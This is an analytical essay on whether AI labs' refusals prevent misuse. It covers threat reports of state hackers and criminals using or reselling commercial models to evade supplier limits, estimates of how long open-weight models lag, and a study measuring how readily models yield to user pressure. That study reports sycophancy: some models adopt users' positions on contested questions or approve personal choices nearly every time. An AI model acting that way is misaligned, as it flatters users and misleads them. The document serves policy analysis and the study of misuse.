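Labs publish threat reports on accounts they have closed for hacking, fraud or propaganda. In one case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching posts online, but they had attracted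 little attention. Nobody can tell whether the campaign would have worked better with ChatGPT.

Other abusers do not choose the least restricted model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers could have downloaded a capable Chinese model and run it unmonitored, but they presumably chose Claude because it was better at the task. Their choice also exposed them, since Anthropic could close their accounts, warn the victims and inform the authorities, which the maker of a downloaded model cannot do.

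Criminals also take access to commercial models and resell it. In February 2026, Google reported that a service advertised to criminals as a private, purpose-built AI relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. Its customers may have thought they had switched to an unrestricted supplier, but they were still using models from companies that prohibit such work. As with the pornography sites, evading a supplier's limits can be more attractive than switching to a worse product.

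Some attackers use downloadable models. In July 2025, Ukraine's government cyber-response team reported that malware used against Ukrainian officials relied on Qwen, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The team linked the attack to a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence. The attackers used Qwen through an online hosting service, so their access still went through a company.

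We cannot calculate a displacement share from these reports. A lab sees the abusers who stay or return, but it cannot see anyone who switches to a model running on a private computer, so its reports undercount moves to open-weight models. Investigators can sometimes identify such a model after an attack, but many attacks leave no trace of which AI helped to prepare them.

#### How long a refusal can delay an attack

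How much an abuser loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). If every leading lab refused a new kind of hacking, someone relying on open-weight models would typically have to wait about half a year for the same ability. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The two estimates cover different abilities, so they can't show a trend, but neither suggests that a refusal works for long.

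The effect of that delay depends on the length of the period considered. Suppose a refused use would do one unit of harm a month for two years. If no open-weight model can support it for the first 6.5 months, and 80 percent of it goes ahead afterwards with the same harm per use, the total falls from 24 units to 14. Refusal therefore prevents about 42 percent of the harm. Over five years, it would prevent about 29 percent.

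The delay could prevent more than this if potential victims use the time well. Anthropic offered Mythos for defensive work so that defenders could find and repair flaws before a similar model became freely available. But half a year is a short time for a hospital or water company with old equipment. The delay also disappears if even one leading lab agrees to the use, because an abuser then doesn't need to wait for open-weight models.

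An average lag is also only a rough guide to how long a refusal delays any particular misuse. Writing a convincing fraudulent message does not require the newest model, so a refusal may cause no delay. For an attack that only the very best models can carry out, the delay could be longer than seven months. Once an open-weight model is good enough for the misuse, its makers cannot withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards.

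### The most permissive model depends on the topic

A refused user needs a model that will accept that particular request, and a model that is easy to persuade on one topic may be firm on another. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) measured how often eight models from eight developers gave in to a user. They asked each model 200 questions, then pushed an answer or opinion three times, more directly each time. If a question had a known answer, they pushed a wrong one. Two other AI models judged whether the model had adopted the user's position by the end, and three people checked a sample of the judgments.

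The models gave up simple facts only 1.3 percent of the time, with little difference between them. They differed far more on questions whose answers nobody could check.

| Topic | Least yielding | Most yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Contested political questions | Grok-4.3, 0.4% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 51.4% |
| Quantities that nobody knows | Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B, 0% | Gemini-3-Flash, 35.6% |
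| Personal choices | Grok-4.3, 38.6% | Gemini-3-Flash, 99.5% |

DeepSeek's model was the most likely to take a user's side on a political question, and Gemini-3-Flash was the easiest to persuade to approve a personal decision. The topic explained about 3.5 times as much of the variation in yielding as the model did.

Grok was the firmest model on two of these topics, although a few months earlier a Grok product had been the most permissive of the leading chatbots with sexualised images. A lab's overall reputation therefore does not reliably predict where a refused use will go. Claude Sonnet 5 never invented an unknowable quantity, but it endorsed the user's personal choice in 44 percent of conversations.

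Settings can also affect how often a model endorses personal choices. When Yang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 reason at length before answering, it endorsed them in 25 percent of conversations. The same change hardly affected OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, which endorsed them in about 90 percent either way. Which of two suppliers' models endorses more often can therefore depend on the version or setting a customer buys.

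These percentages measure how easily a model gives in to disagreement, not whether it helps with dangerous requests. The tests included no requests for help with an attack, and a model that agrees too readily about someone's career may still refuse to write malicious software. The models also ran without the instructions and filters that labs add to their products. To identify the least constrained supplier directly, researchers would need to test each finished product with the same harmful requests, one category of misuse at a time.
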